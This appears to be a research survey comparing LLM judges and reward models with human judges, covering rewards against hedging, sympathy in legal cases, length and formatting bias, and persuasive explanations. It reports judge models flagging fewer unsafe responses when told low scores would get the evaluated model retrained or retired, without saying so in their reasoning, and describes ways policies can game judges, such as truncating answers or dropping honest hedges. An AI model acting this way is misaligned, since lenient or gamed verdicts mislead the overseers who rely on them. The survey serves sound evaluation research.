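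Suppose a policy can answer a question with either "The bridge opened in 1932" or "I'm not sure, but the bridge opened in 1932". Both answers make the same claim and are equally likely to be correct, with probability $p$. If the judge reacts as GPT-4o did to GPT-4's answers in EMBER, it accepts a correct answer 92.7% of the time without the hedge and 73.7% with it. For a wrong answer, the figures are 17.9% and 11.4%. Removing the hedge therefore raises the chance of acceptance by

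$$0.190\,p + 0.065\,(1-p).$$

If a claim has a 60% chance of being correct, omitting the hedge raises its chance of acceptance from 48.8% to 62.8%. Acceptance becomes more likely whatever the claim's chance of being correct, so training on this judge's verdicts would reward the policy for omitting hedges even when the claim is probably wrong.

The loss of hedges also makes human oversight less efficient. If the policy answers 60 easy questions with 95% accuracy and 40 hard ones with 50% accuracy, it makes about 23 errors, 20 of them on the hard questions. If it hedges only on the hard questions, a reviewer with time to check 40 answers can check those and find 20 of the errors. If it never hedges, a reviewer who checks 40 answers at random will find about 9.

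Replacing the LLM judge with people would not necessarily remove this incentive. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly people rated its quality. The correlation may partly reflect real quality, since a model that knows the answer has reason to sound confident. They also found that Llama 2 13B, a model trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, was more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. The models differed in other ways, so this is only preliminary evidence that such training encourages assertiveness.

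Some developers are trying to train models in the opposite direction. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) presents a method for making a model's wording match its uncertainty. The researchers used an LLM judge to rate how assertive a statement sounded, from 0 to 1, without asking it whether the statement was true. Rating assertiveness separately from truth lets a developer check whether a hedge was appropriate instead of treating every hedge as a flaw. But if the model later trains on the verdicts of a judge that penalises hedges, it may stop expressing its uncertainty faithfully.

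A reward can favor honesty if it compares stated confidence with the outcome. Under one such rule, the Brier score, a policy that states confidence $c$ receives a penalty of $(1-c)^2$ if the answer is correct and $c^2$ if it is wrong. For a claim with a 60% chance of being correct, the expected penalty is 0.24 if the policy states 60% confidence and 0.40 if it claims certainty. But this requires knowing which answers are correct. Developers can know that for questions with an answer key, but not for work that people cannot check, where an honest statement of doubt would be most useful.

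## Emotion, sympathy and flattery

An emotional appeal can be about the people in a case, the writer of an answer, or the judge. Most research on human judges is about litigants, whom judges and jurors often pity or dislike. It includes two experiments with US federal judges that Posner and Saran later repeated with language models. The models decided the same cases as the judges, so these experiments are the closest comparisons available between the two.

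### The war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) tested whether legally irrelevant facts about a defendant sway professional judges. 32 federal judges each spent 55 minutes on a lightly edited appeal from an international tribunal, with briefs that focused on one easily understood point of law. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether a precedent (an earlier ruling on the same point) supported the trial court's decision.

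The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors whom the researchers surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

Spamann and Klöhn (2023), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 91 students from elite US law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the law and not their sympathies. They also read the documents in a different pattern and gave different reasons for their decisions.

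When Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the appeal, it behaved like the students. Posner and Saran tried to make it decide more like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. They write in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that even the answers that acknowledged the sympathetic facts dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

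The human result is imprecise because only about 16 judges saw each defendant, which gives the 45-point gap a margin of error of up to about 30 points either way. Spamann and Klöhn also describe the precedent as weak, so a judge who gave it little weight may have read the law more accurately than a model that followed it closely.

A larger experiment does support the main finding. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) had 299 judges from seven countries decide an international criminal appeal and choose a sentence. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, which they estimated to be smaller than the effect of irrelevant facts about the defendant.

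### The car accident

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case and found no evidence that the judges favored the more sympathetic party. With only about 30 judges in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but it would probably have detected a gap of 45 points.

The outcome of the case depended on which state's law applied. Klerman and Spamann varied the court (Wyoming or South Dakota), whether the accident happened in Kansas and the parties lived in Nebraska or the reverse, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. Some judges had to follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place of the accident, while others had to follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

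Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5 in a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*. GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors.

The judges' 52% accuracy is close to what random guessing between the two states would produce, but the judges were not necessarily guessing. Klerman and Spamann found that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to cap the damages. A judge who always did this would be legally correct about half the time, because the experiment balanced the two states' roles. Klerman and Spamann also detected some bias towards plaintiffs, and found that judges who should have applied the looser standard tended to apply the fixed rule instead.

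GPT-5 had a perfect record, so sympathy never changed its decision. Klerman and Spamann found no effect of sympathy on the judges either, so GPT-5 and the judges differed only in how closely they followed the law. The war-crimes appeal is therefore the only one of the two cases where sympathy swayed people but not a model.

The 100% score also comes from only eight versions of one case. Running a model on them many times measures its consistency, not its accuracy on other cases. The human study had been public for years, so GPT-5's training data may have included it.

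### Whether sympathy is an error

Posner and Saran argue that a judge who follows the law more closely is not necessarily better, because human judges' ability to depart from a rule when it would produce a bad outcome is a strength. They add that GPT-4o decided much as the law students did, and that most people would agree those students were not qualified to be judges. Posner also asked "Would you want law students to be judges?" in a 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School.

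The comparison with students is suggestive but not conclusive, because experienced judges may be better than students at most of the job and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's character.

A stronger argument is that sympathy has sometimes improved the law. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) describes how US Supreme Court Justice William Brennan credited *Goldberg v. Kelly*, one of his most famous opinions, to empathy for people who might wrongly lose their welfare benefits. That empathy led to a principle that applied to everyone in the same position.

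Something similar might justify the judges who ignored the damages cap, if they thought such caps were unfair to injured people in general. The verdicts in the war-crimes appeal are harder to justify, because the legal question was the same for both defendants. The judges never wrote down a principled reason for treating them differently. They may have had one anyway, since a judge who admits to being emotional risks looking undisciplined and partial.

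Judges can also follow a rule and object to it openly. In *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), Cynthia Norton, the chief judge of a US bankruptcy court, discusses the GPT-4o study with the law professor Nancy Rapoport. If the law and the evidence compelled a bad result, Norton would apply the law, perhaps with a footnote saying she disliked the result, and urge the higher court to reconsider. An LLM judge could similarly score an answer according to its instructions and separately report that the instructions seem wrong. Developers could then correct the instructions without guessing why a score was unexpected.

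Experiments suggest that many judges lack this restraint. Wistrich and colleagues ran six experiments with sitting judges, on subjects including illegal immigration, medical marijuana, credit card debt and pollution, and concluded that judges apparently cannot set aside their feelings about litigants. Jurors' sympathies also matter, though perhaps less than trial lawyers believe. An older study by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, cited by Wistrich and colleagues, traced about 20% of disagreements between judge and jury in criminal cases to the jury's sympathies.

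Emotional evidence can also make jurors harsher. In a 2006 mock-jury experiment, David Bright and Jane Goodman-Delahunty found that gruesome photographs made participants angrier at the defendant and more likely to convict, but gruesome written descriptions did not. Tests that give models only text may therefore leave out the kind of emotional evidence that sways people most.

### Obedience to instructions

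A model's response to sympathy may depend mainly on the instructions in its prompt. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions, people balanced the law against what seemed just in the particular case. But the models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law, and disregarded the law when instructed to decide by justice.

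Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. Telling them to consider sympathy for the litigants, or asking them to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people.

These results cast doubt on Posner's explanation that models follow rules because they learn the law's "official story" from published opinions. A model that had learned only that story should have trouble setting the rules aside, but a different instruction was enough to make it do so. GPT-4o may therefore have been unmoved by the war-crimes defendant more because it was deciding a legal appeal than because it is generally unaffected by emotion.

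For LLM judges, this would make the scoring criteria important. Rating how helpful or considerate an answer is may require a judge to take feelings into account, which gives an emotional appeal more room to influence the score than it would have if the judge were checking a sum.

Katz and Zamir also found much less random variation among the models' decisions than among people's. Consistency is usually an advantage, but it means a bias in one model can affect every verdict in the same direction.

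### Victims and prestige

Models can favor victims more than people do when judging a person's character. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models for the virtuous victim effect, people's tendency to see someone as more moral because they have suffered harm. In one story, a student lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The student behaves the same way in both versions, but all five models rated her trustworthiness and moral character higher when the classmate broke the iPad.

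Liu also tested halo effects, in which a favorable impression of one trait influences unrelated judgments. The table compares the models' results with earlier findings about people. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers for the last two rows, so the averages in those rows cover four models.

| Change in the story | Effect measured | Models' average | Models' range | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
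| The classmate breaks the iPad | Student's moral rating, out of 9 | +1.1 | +0.5 to +1.9 | +0.5 |
| An employer accused of discrimination is prestigious | Compensation, as a multiple | 2.1 | 1.6 to 3.0 | 3.0 |
| An embezzler is a doctor instead of a receptionist | Sentence in years | +0.2 | −0.3 to +1.1 | +0.7 |
| An expert on the defendant's mental state is from Ohio State instead of Yale | Likelihood of a death sentence, out of 10 | +0.4 | +0.1 to +0.6 | +1.5 |

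The victim effect was about twice as large in the models as in people, while the effects of prestige were mostly smaller in the models. These comparisons are rough because the human figures come from separate studies with different materials, and the figure for employers comes from an analysis of real cases. Liu also averaged only ten answers from each model for each version, and the answers varied widely. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

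Some of these reactions may also be reasonable. A doctor who steals from patients arguably betrays more trust than a receptionist who does the same, and a court may set higher damages for a company that can afford them.

Another of Liu's findings has almost no support. People tend to rate a sexual assault victim lower if the victim had initially consented to intimacy, and Liu reports that models do not. But only the two ChatGPT models gave usable ratings for both versions of the case, and both gave the victim the maximum rating of 9 each time, so the experiment could not have detected this bias.

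The iPad result is compatible with the finding that a sympathetic defendant did not sway GPT-4o, because Liu asked for an opinion of a person and Posner and Saran asked for a legal ruling. No decision in the iPad story depended on the student's character. An experimenter could test whether a model's sympathy affects its verdicts by having it rate a litigant's character and then decide that litigant's case.

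### Pity for the author and praise for the judge

Courts can sometimes show a defendant mercy in sentencing, but an author's difficult circumstances cannot make a wrong sum right. Hwang and colleagues found that adding appeals to pity to wrong maths solutions slightly lowered their scores on average, and that flattering the judge's expertise had almost no effect.

These appeals may fail because they come from the person who stands to gain, as did the emotional statements that could hurt defendants in Wu's experiment. If so, the same hardship should help the author more when the judge's instructions mention it as background than when the author brings it up.

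The emotional rewrites that cost answers many comparisons in Lukassen and colleagues' tests are a separate matter, because they didn't ask for sympathy.

### The consequences of a verdict

If a judge's instructions describe what will happen to the model under evaluation, the description could work like a plea from the model, even though the model made none. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta (2026) tested this with 1,520 responses from three safety and quality benchmarks, ranging from clearly safe to overtly harmful. Three judge models assessed each response several times, producing 18,240 verdicts. The responses stayed the same, while a sentence in the judge's instructions varied. Some versions included a warning that low scores would lead the developer to retrain or retire the model.

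The judges became more lenient when they received these warnings. In the largest shift Gupta found, the share of responses they flagged as unsafe fell by 9.8 percentage points, a relative drop of 30%, which implies a fall from about 33% to 23%.

People also seem to become more lenient when a verdict has severe consequences. In a 1978 mock-jury experiment, Norbert Kerr found that participants were less willing to convict when the crime carried a heavier penalty. This can be a rational response to the cost of a mistake. Let $a$ be the cost of flagging a safe response and $b$ the cost of passing an unsafe one. A judge that wants to minimise the expected cost should flag a response only if the probability that it is unsafe exceeds

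$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad. It rises to 75% if the threat of retraining makes a false alarm three times as bad as a miss, so the judge should then flag fewer responses.

However, this account does not explain another of Gupta's results. *Context Over Content* also included a version that presented deployment as a reward, and the judges again became more lenient. By this account, they should have become stricter, because releasing an unsafe model could harm many people, which makes a miss worse. If a miss were three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would fall to 25%.

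Something like sympathy for the model would explain both results, because a lenient verdict helps the model avoid retraining and get deployed. But any mention of consequences might make judges more reluctant to flag a response, whoever is affected. An experimenter could test these explanations by telling judges about consequences for someone else, such as a user whom an unsafe answer might harm. If this made the judges stricter, their leniency would not be a reaction to consequences in general.

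Either explanation is a problem for the view that content matters more than cues, since the sentence about consequences contained no information about the response. The similarity to Kerr's mock jurors fits the shared-weaknesses view better, though it doesn't show that the same process influences LLM judges and jurors.

The LLM judges never mentioned the consequences in the reasoning they wrote before their verdicts, just as the federal judges in the war-crimes appeal left the defendant's character out of their reasons. Replacing an LLM judge with a person would therefore not by itself make the influence of sympathy easier to detect.

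American courts usually don't tell jurors what sentence a defendant faces, and developers can likewise leave the consequences out of an LLM judge's instructions. This may not be enough to hide them in safety assessments, because a model judging whether another model's answers are harmful could infer from the task alone that a bad result might lead to retraining or delay a release.

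## Length and formatting

A preference for longer answers was one of the first biases researchers found in LLM judges. It is easier to correct for than biases involving tone or emotion, because a program can count words. But longer answers often contain more useful information, so preferring them is not always wrong.

### The repetitive list

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges would reward repetition. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. A list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the longer version.

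Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three judges declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so they weren't picking at random. The sample is tiny and the judges are long obsolete, but the gap was an early sign that a better judge could resist crude padding.

### Correcting win rates for length

Asking a model for more detail is a subtler way to lengthen its answers. It worked well on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which a judge compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline. A model's win rate is the average probability the judge gives to its answer being better, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

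In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told models either to be as concise as possible without omitting necessary information or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates in percent, before and after correcting for length.

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
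| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 41 percentage points. The weakest model, Alpaca 7B, gained almost nothing from giving more detail, so length did not make up for the poor quality of its answers.

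The correction uses a regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each instruction:

$$P(\text{win}) = \operatorname{logistic}\left(q + \phi\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right) + d\right), \qquad \operatorname{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $q$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta L$ is how much longer its answer is, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $d$ adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much the verdicts depend on length. If a model wins more often on the instructions where its answers are relatively long, $\phi$ is positive. Dubois and colleagues fit the equation to the judge's verdicts, set the length term to zero, and recalculate the win rate.

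Suppose a model's answer to an instruction is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, with $q = -0.2$, $\phi = 0.8$ and $d = 0$. Since $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$, the length term adds 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is $\operatorname{logistic}(0.41)$, or 60%. Without the length term it is $\operatorname{logistic}(-0.2)$, or 45%, so the model is favored only because its answer is longer. An answer two standard deviations longer would raise the chance only to 64%, because tanh flattens out as length increases.

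The correction changed the leaderboard considerably. GPT-4's June 2023 version, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and the ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, increased from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If the improvement is real, the judge had been giving length more weight than people do.

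Correcting for length also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of $\phi$ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

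Arena-Hard v2, a newer benchmark with an LLM judge, also corrects for length with a similar built-in term, according to *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026).

### What Chatbot Arena's voters reward

Human votes needed a similar correction. On Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that ran the site, added length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model behind the site's rankings. It measured each feature as the difference between the two answers divided by their total, so 20 extra words count much more between short answers than between long ones.

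| Feature | Coefficient, all features together | Coefficient, formatting only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | not included |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

When two answers are otherwise evenly matched, an answer with one more unit of relative length on this scale has a 56% chance of winning, while an answer with one more unit of lists has a less than 51% chance. Lists seem to matter much more when the regression leaves out length, so most of the voters' apparent preference for lists is a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

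With both length and formatting taken into account, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that these are only correlations. For example, a model that works through a problem step by step will write a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right, and the regression may credit length for both. The site later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, which Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

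### Reward models and people on the same pairs

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran a perturbation test on four reward models, three LLM judges and people, rather than relying on correlations. They tested five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness, and flattery, which here means agreeing with the user rather than praising the judge.

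For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote 100 answers to strengthen it, then rewrote the results to weaken it again. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original answer, so that both would have any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

The reward models preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models also chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, far more often than people did, although the human judges for vagueness were the researchers themselves. But the reward models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did.

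The reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, but the LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Praise for the judge had almost no effect in Hwang and colleagues' tests, so a judge may favor answers that flatter the user even if praise for the judge itself has little effect on its choices.

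The results for length have two weaknesses. First, the longer answers added some information as well as words. In the published example, a sentence on the benefits of exercise gains a recommended 30 minutes a day and a mention of stress hormones. Second, people disagreed about which answer was better. The reported agreement rate for length implies that they were unanimous on only about one pair in six. The overall gap of 26 points is too large to be noise, but the human majority on any single pair is a poor standard for calling a model's verdict wrong.

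Bharadwaj and colleagues trace the bias to the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers in that data was structured, human annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that reward models exaggerate such patterns. That explanation doesn't fit jargon well, because the reward models favored it 47.5% of the time, slightly less often than the annotators did. Instead, people judged jargon differently in the two settings, tolerating it in ordinary answers and rejecting it when it was the main difference. Jargon often accompanies expertise in ordinary answers, so training on them does little to teach a reward model to tell the two apart.

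Retraining on examples where the padded answer was worse reduced the reward models' preference for length from 60.1% to about 45%. Their disagreement with the human majority fell by only 3.4 points, which could easily be chance.

### Number of arguments and length of essays

People on Chatbot Arena rewarded length, but the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment mostly rejected it. Differences in content probably explain much of this, since the longer answers on Chatbot Arena were not rewrites of the shorter ones. The dual-process account suggests another reason. Arena users can vote on a quick impression, whereas the experiment's annotators had to justify each choice in writing, which gave them more reason to read closely.

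Petty and Cacioppo tested whether the effect of length on persuasion depends on the reader's personal stake in the issue (*The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, 1984). In one experiment, students read either three or nine arguments for a proposal, all strong or all weak. When the proposal would not affect them, students agreed more after nine arguments than after three, regardless of quality. When it would affect them, more strong arguments increased agreement, but more weak ones reduced it. In another experiment, adding three weak arguments to three strong ones increased agreement only among students whom the proposal would not affect.

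LLM judges show a similar split. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding in Lukassen and colleagues' tests, as the uninvolved students did, while the 2026 judges marked it down. Since a model has no stake in the verdict, the more likely explanation is that the newer judges are better at detecting that the extra text adds nothing.

Professional graders also tend to give higher marks to longer work. In 2005, Les Perelman, who directed undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined sample essays from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. He told the New York Times that someone who graded them by length alone would be right more than 90% of the time. The examiners had chosen these samples to illustrate each grade, so the pattern may be weaker in ordinary essays. The pattern also doesn't show that graders reward padding, because a student with more to say will usually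 write more in the 25 minutes allowed.

### Where length bias stands in 2026

Recent studies disagree about length bias, sometimes for the same judge. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, on pairs of answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. For every judge, the correlation between the answers' difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, which is practically zero.

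*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) instead used Gemini 2.5 Flash to expand 50 answers to almost three times their length without adding facts. It also tested pairs with the same content, one version in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. In the table, a score of +1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted version, and −1 means it always chose the other.

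| Judge | Longer version | Markdown version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Norman and colleagues also tested all five of these judges. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, had a correlation of 0.001 in their study but strongly preferred padding in Soumik's test. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) supports Soumik's result for this judge, which favored longer answers by 9.9 points more than human annotators did.

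Norman and colleagues' correlation comes from ordinary answers, where a judge's preference for length can go unnoticed if the longer answers happen to be worse. Soumik's pairs isolate the effect of padding, but there are only 50 of them. Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12 is therefore a net difference of six pairs, which is weak evidence that it prefers shorter answers.

Soumik also tested whether the judges could recognise when extra length was useful. When one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text, all five judges chose the complete one 88 to 100% of the time.

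Formatting swayed most of these judges more than padding did. Two human annotators chose the markdown version in 57% of 30 pairs, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73 to 97%. But Bharadwaj and colleagues' much larger group of annotators liked structure about as much as reward models did, so it is unclear whether LLM judges overvalue formatting.

Other recent results suggest that the direction of the bias depends on the task:

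- **Medical answers:** In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling an answer's length went with a rise of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings, after adjustment for the question and the model that wrote it.
- **Translation:** Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, found that automatic quality measures, including LLM judges, predicted more errors in longer translations even when there were none, and preferred shorter ones.
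- **Reasoning:** In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a judge that compared written reasoning chose the longer version less than half the time.

These differences make sense if judges reward coverage in medical advice and penalize mistakes in translation, since a longer text has more room for both. But judges also tend to choose the longer answer when people see no difference. In *PRIMEAPE*, when human annotators declared a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

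Human voters on Chatbot Arena reward length too, which gives some support to the shared-weaknesses view. The content-over-cues view fits the 2026 judges that marked down padding, but not Llama 3.3 70B or the Gemini models. No single rule about length covers all current judges, so a developer has to test the judge they plan to use on their own task.

### Why length is hard to remove

Suppose two answers recommend the same medicine, but one is 40 words longer because it warns about a dangerous interaction with another drug. A judge should prefer the longer answer, and a correction that treats the two as equally long may take away credit for the warning. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides what judges reward into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information,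 which does.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows how a correlation between length and score can mislead a researcher. Six LLM judges scored answers against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher, with a typical rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74. But two models whose answers averaged about 230 and 520 characters had almost the same average scores, 0.875 and 0.868. The judges seem to have rewarded the points an answer covered rather than its length. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the shorter answers may have been better and a bonus for length may have raised the longer ones to about the same score.

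Pressure to be brief can make models omit critical information. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models with and without a stored note that the user prefers short answers. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's typical answer shrank from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%. The models cut optional material more heavily than critical material. Across all five, the rate of missing critical items rose by 14 percentage points, but by only 3 points when the researchers compared answers of the same length, so most of the increase came from the answers being shorter. A judge that penalised length during training could push a policy towards the same omissions.

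Rewarding length does not ensure that answers include the important items. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer but no better on the criteria that mattered for safety.

Attempts to cancel the bias inside a reward model have had mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems where the correct answer was either the concise one or the verbose one. One built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller type of language model, was right 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. The other four did better when it was concise. The correction raised the accuracy of one of these four, AllenAI's Llama-based model, from 56.2% to 75.5% on verbose correct answers without lowering it on concise ones. It also removed the DeBERTa model's bias, but lowered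 its accuracy to about 46% in both cases, apparently because the model had relied on length for most of its success.

Matching the lengths of training examples may not work either, because other qualities correlate with length. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), researchers trained a model to write more like people talk, using pairs of answers that LLM judges had ranked. The judges chose the shorter answer in 68% of the pairs on which they agreed. When the researchers used pairs that differed in length by at most 30 characters, the model's answers still became shorter, because colloquial language tends to be brief.

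Telling a judge to ignore length changes little. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), adding that instruction left 97 to 99% of verdicts unchanged across four judges. Either the judges were hardly influenced by length to begin with, or they were still influenced by it despite the instruction.

A rubric avoids some of these problems by giving credit for specific content, so padding earns nothing and a necessary warning earns credit even though it adds length. But someone has to know in advance what a complete answer should contain, which is feasible for an exam question but much harder for research that the people in charge do not fully understand.

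## Plausible explanations of wrong answers

Much of a typical answer is explanation. An explanation lets a judge check the steps behind an answer, but it can also make a wrong answer look right. If content matters more than cues, a plausible explanation should sway judges more than a confident tone or a claim of expertise does.

### The same answer with and without an explanation

Cai and colleagues tested how explanations affect judges' ratings of answers to questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions and got 96 of them wrong. Fourteen judge models saw the image, the question and the answer, with or without an explanation, and rated the answer on a four-step scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". They had no reference answer.

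Some explanations were the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini gave with its answer, and others were plain justifications it wrote afterwards. It also rewrote its reasoning with 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, compliments and expert endorsement. The controls were vague text that would fit any image and reasoning about a different image. The table shows averages for the 14 judges.

| Text with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
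|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Original reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive rewrite | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Vague text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning about another image | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Deliberate persuasion was no more effective than a plain justification. Three models rated how rhetorical each technique's explanations were, and the ratings did not correlate with the techniques' effects. Threats, rated the most rhetorical, lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 15.2 percentage points, and dense information, rated the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4.

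However, the rhetoric was fairly mild, with average ratings below 3 out of 5, and every rewrite had to keep the original evidence. The experiment therefore shows that rhetoric adds little to an explanation, but it doesn't show whether rhetoric has an effect without one.

An explanation had to fit the answer to persuade the judges, but it didn't have to be true. Vague text made them slightly stricter, and reasoning about another image made them reject more than half of the correct answers.

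When judges had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" on its own, they still accepted it 36 to 39% of the time when it came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when it came with vague text. Knowing the right answer only partly protected judges. On 70 easier questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations reduced how often they rejected deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

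The effect varied widely between judges. When they saw explanations, the open models rejected wrong answers about 20 points less often, and four of the six proprietary models did so 4 to 13 points less often. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers. On a second set of questions, about everyday scenes, plain justifications slightly lowered these two models' rejection rates.

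The proprietary judges ran with the least reasoning their settings allowed, which may have made them easier to mislead. But when six of the open judges reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, the effect shrank only slightly. The effect grew by about half when those judges saw the explanation and answer as a single response, which is how a chatbot usually presents them.

### Lenient judges and confused judges

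A judge that starts accepting more wrong answers may have become more lenient or worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that a judge forms an impression of how wrong each answer is and rejects the answer if that impression is strong enough. Wrong answers usually seem more wrong than correct ones, but the impressions overlap, so the judge accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones.

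Discriminability, $d'$, measures how well the judge separates wrong answers from correct ones. The criterion, $c$, measures how readily it rejects answers of either kind. If $R_w$ is the share of wrong answers it rejects and $R_c$ the share of correct ones,

$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_c), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_w) + z(R_c)\right].$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so $z(50\%) = 0$, $z(84\%) \approx 1$ and $z(16\%) \approx -1$. Suppose a judge assesses 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, first without explanations and then with them. The table shows two ways its verdicts could change.

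| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | $d'$ | $c$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 | 69% |
| With explanations, more lenient | 50 | 16 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 67% |
| With explanations, confused | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

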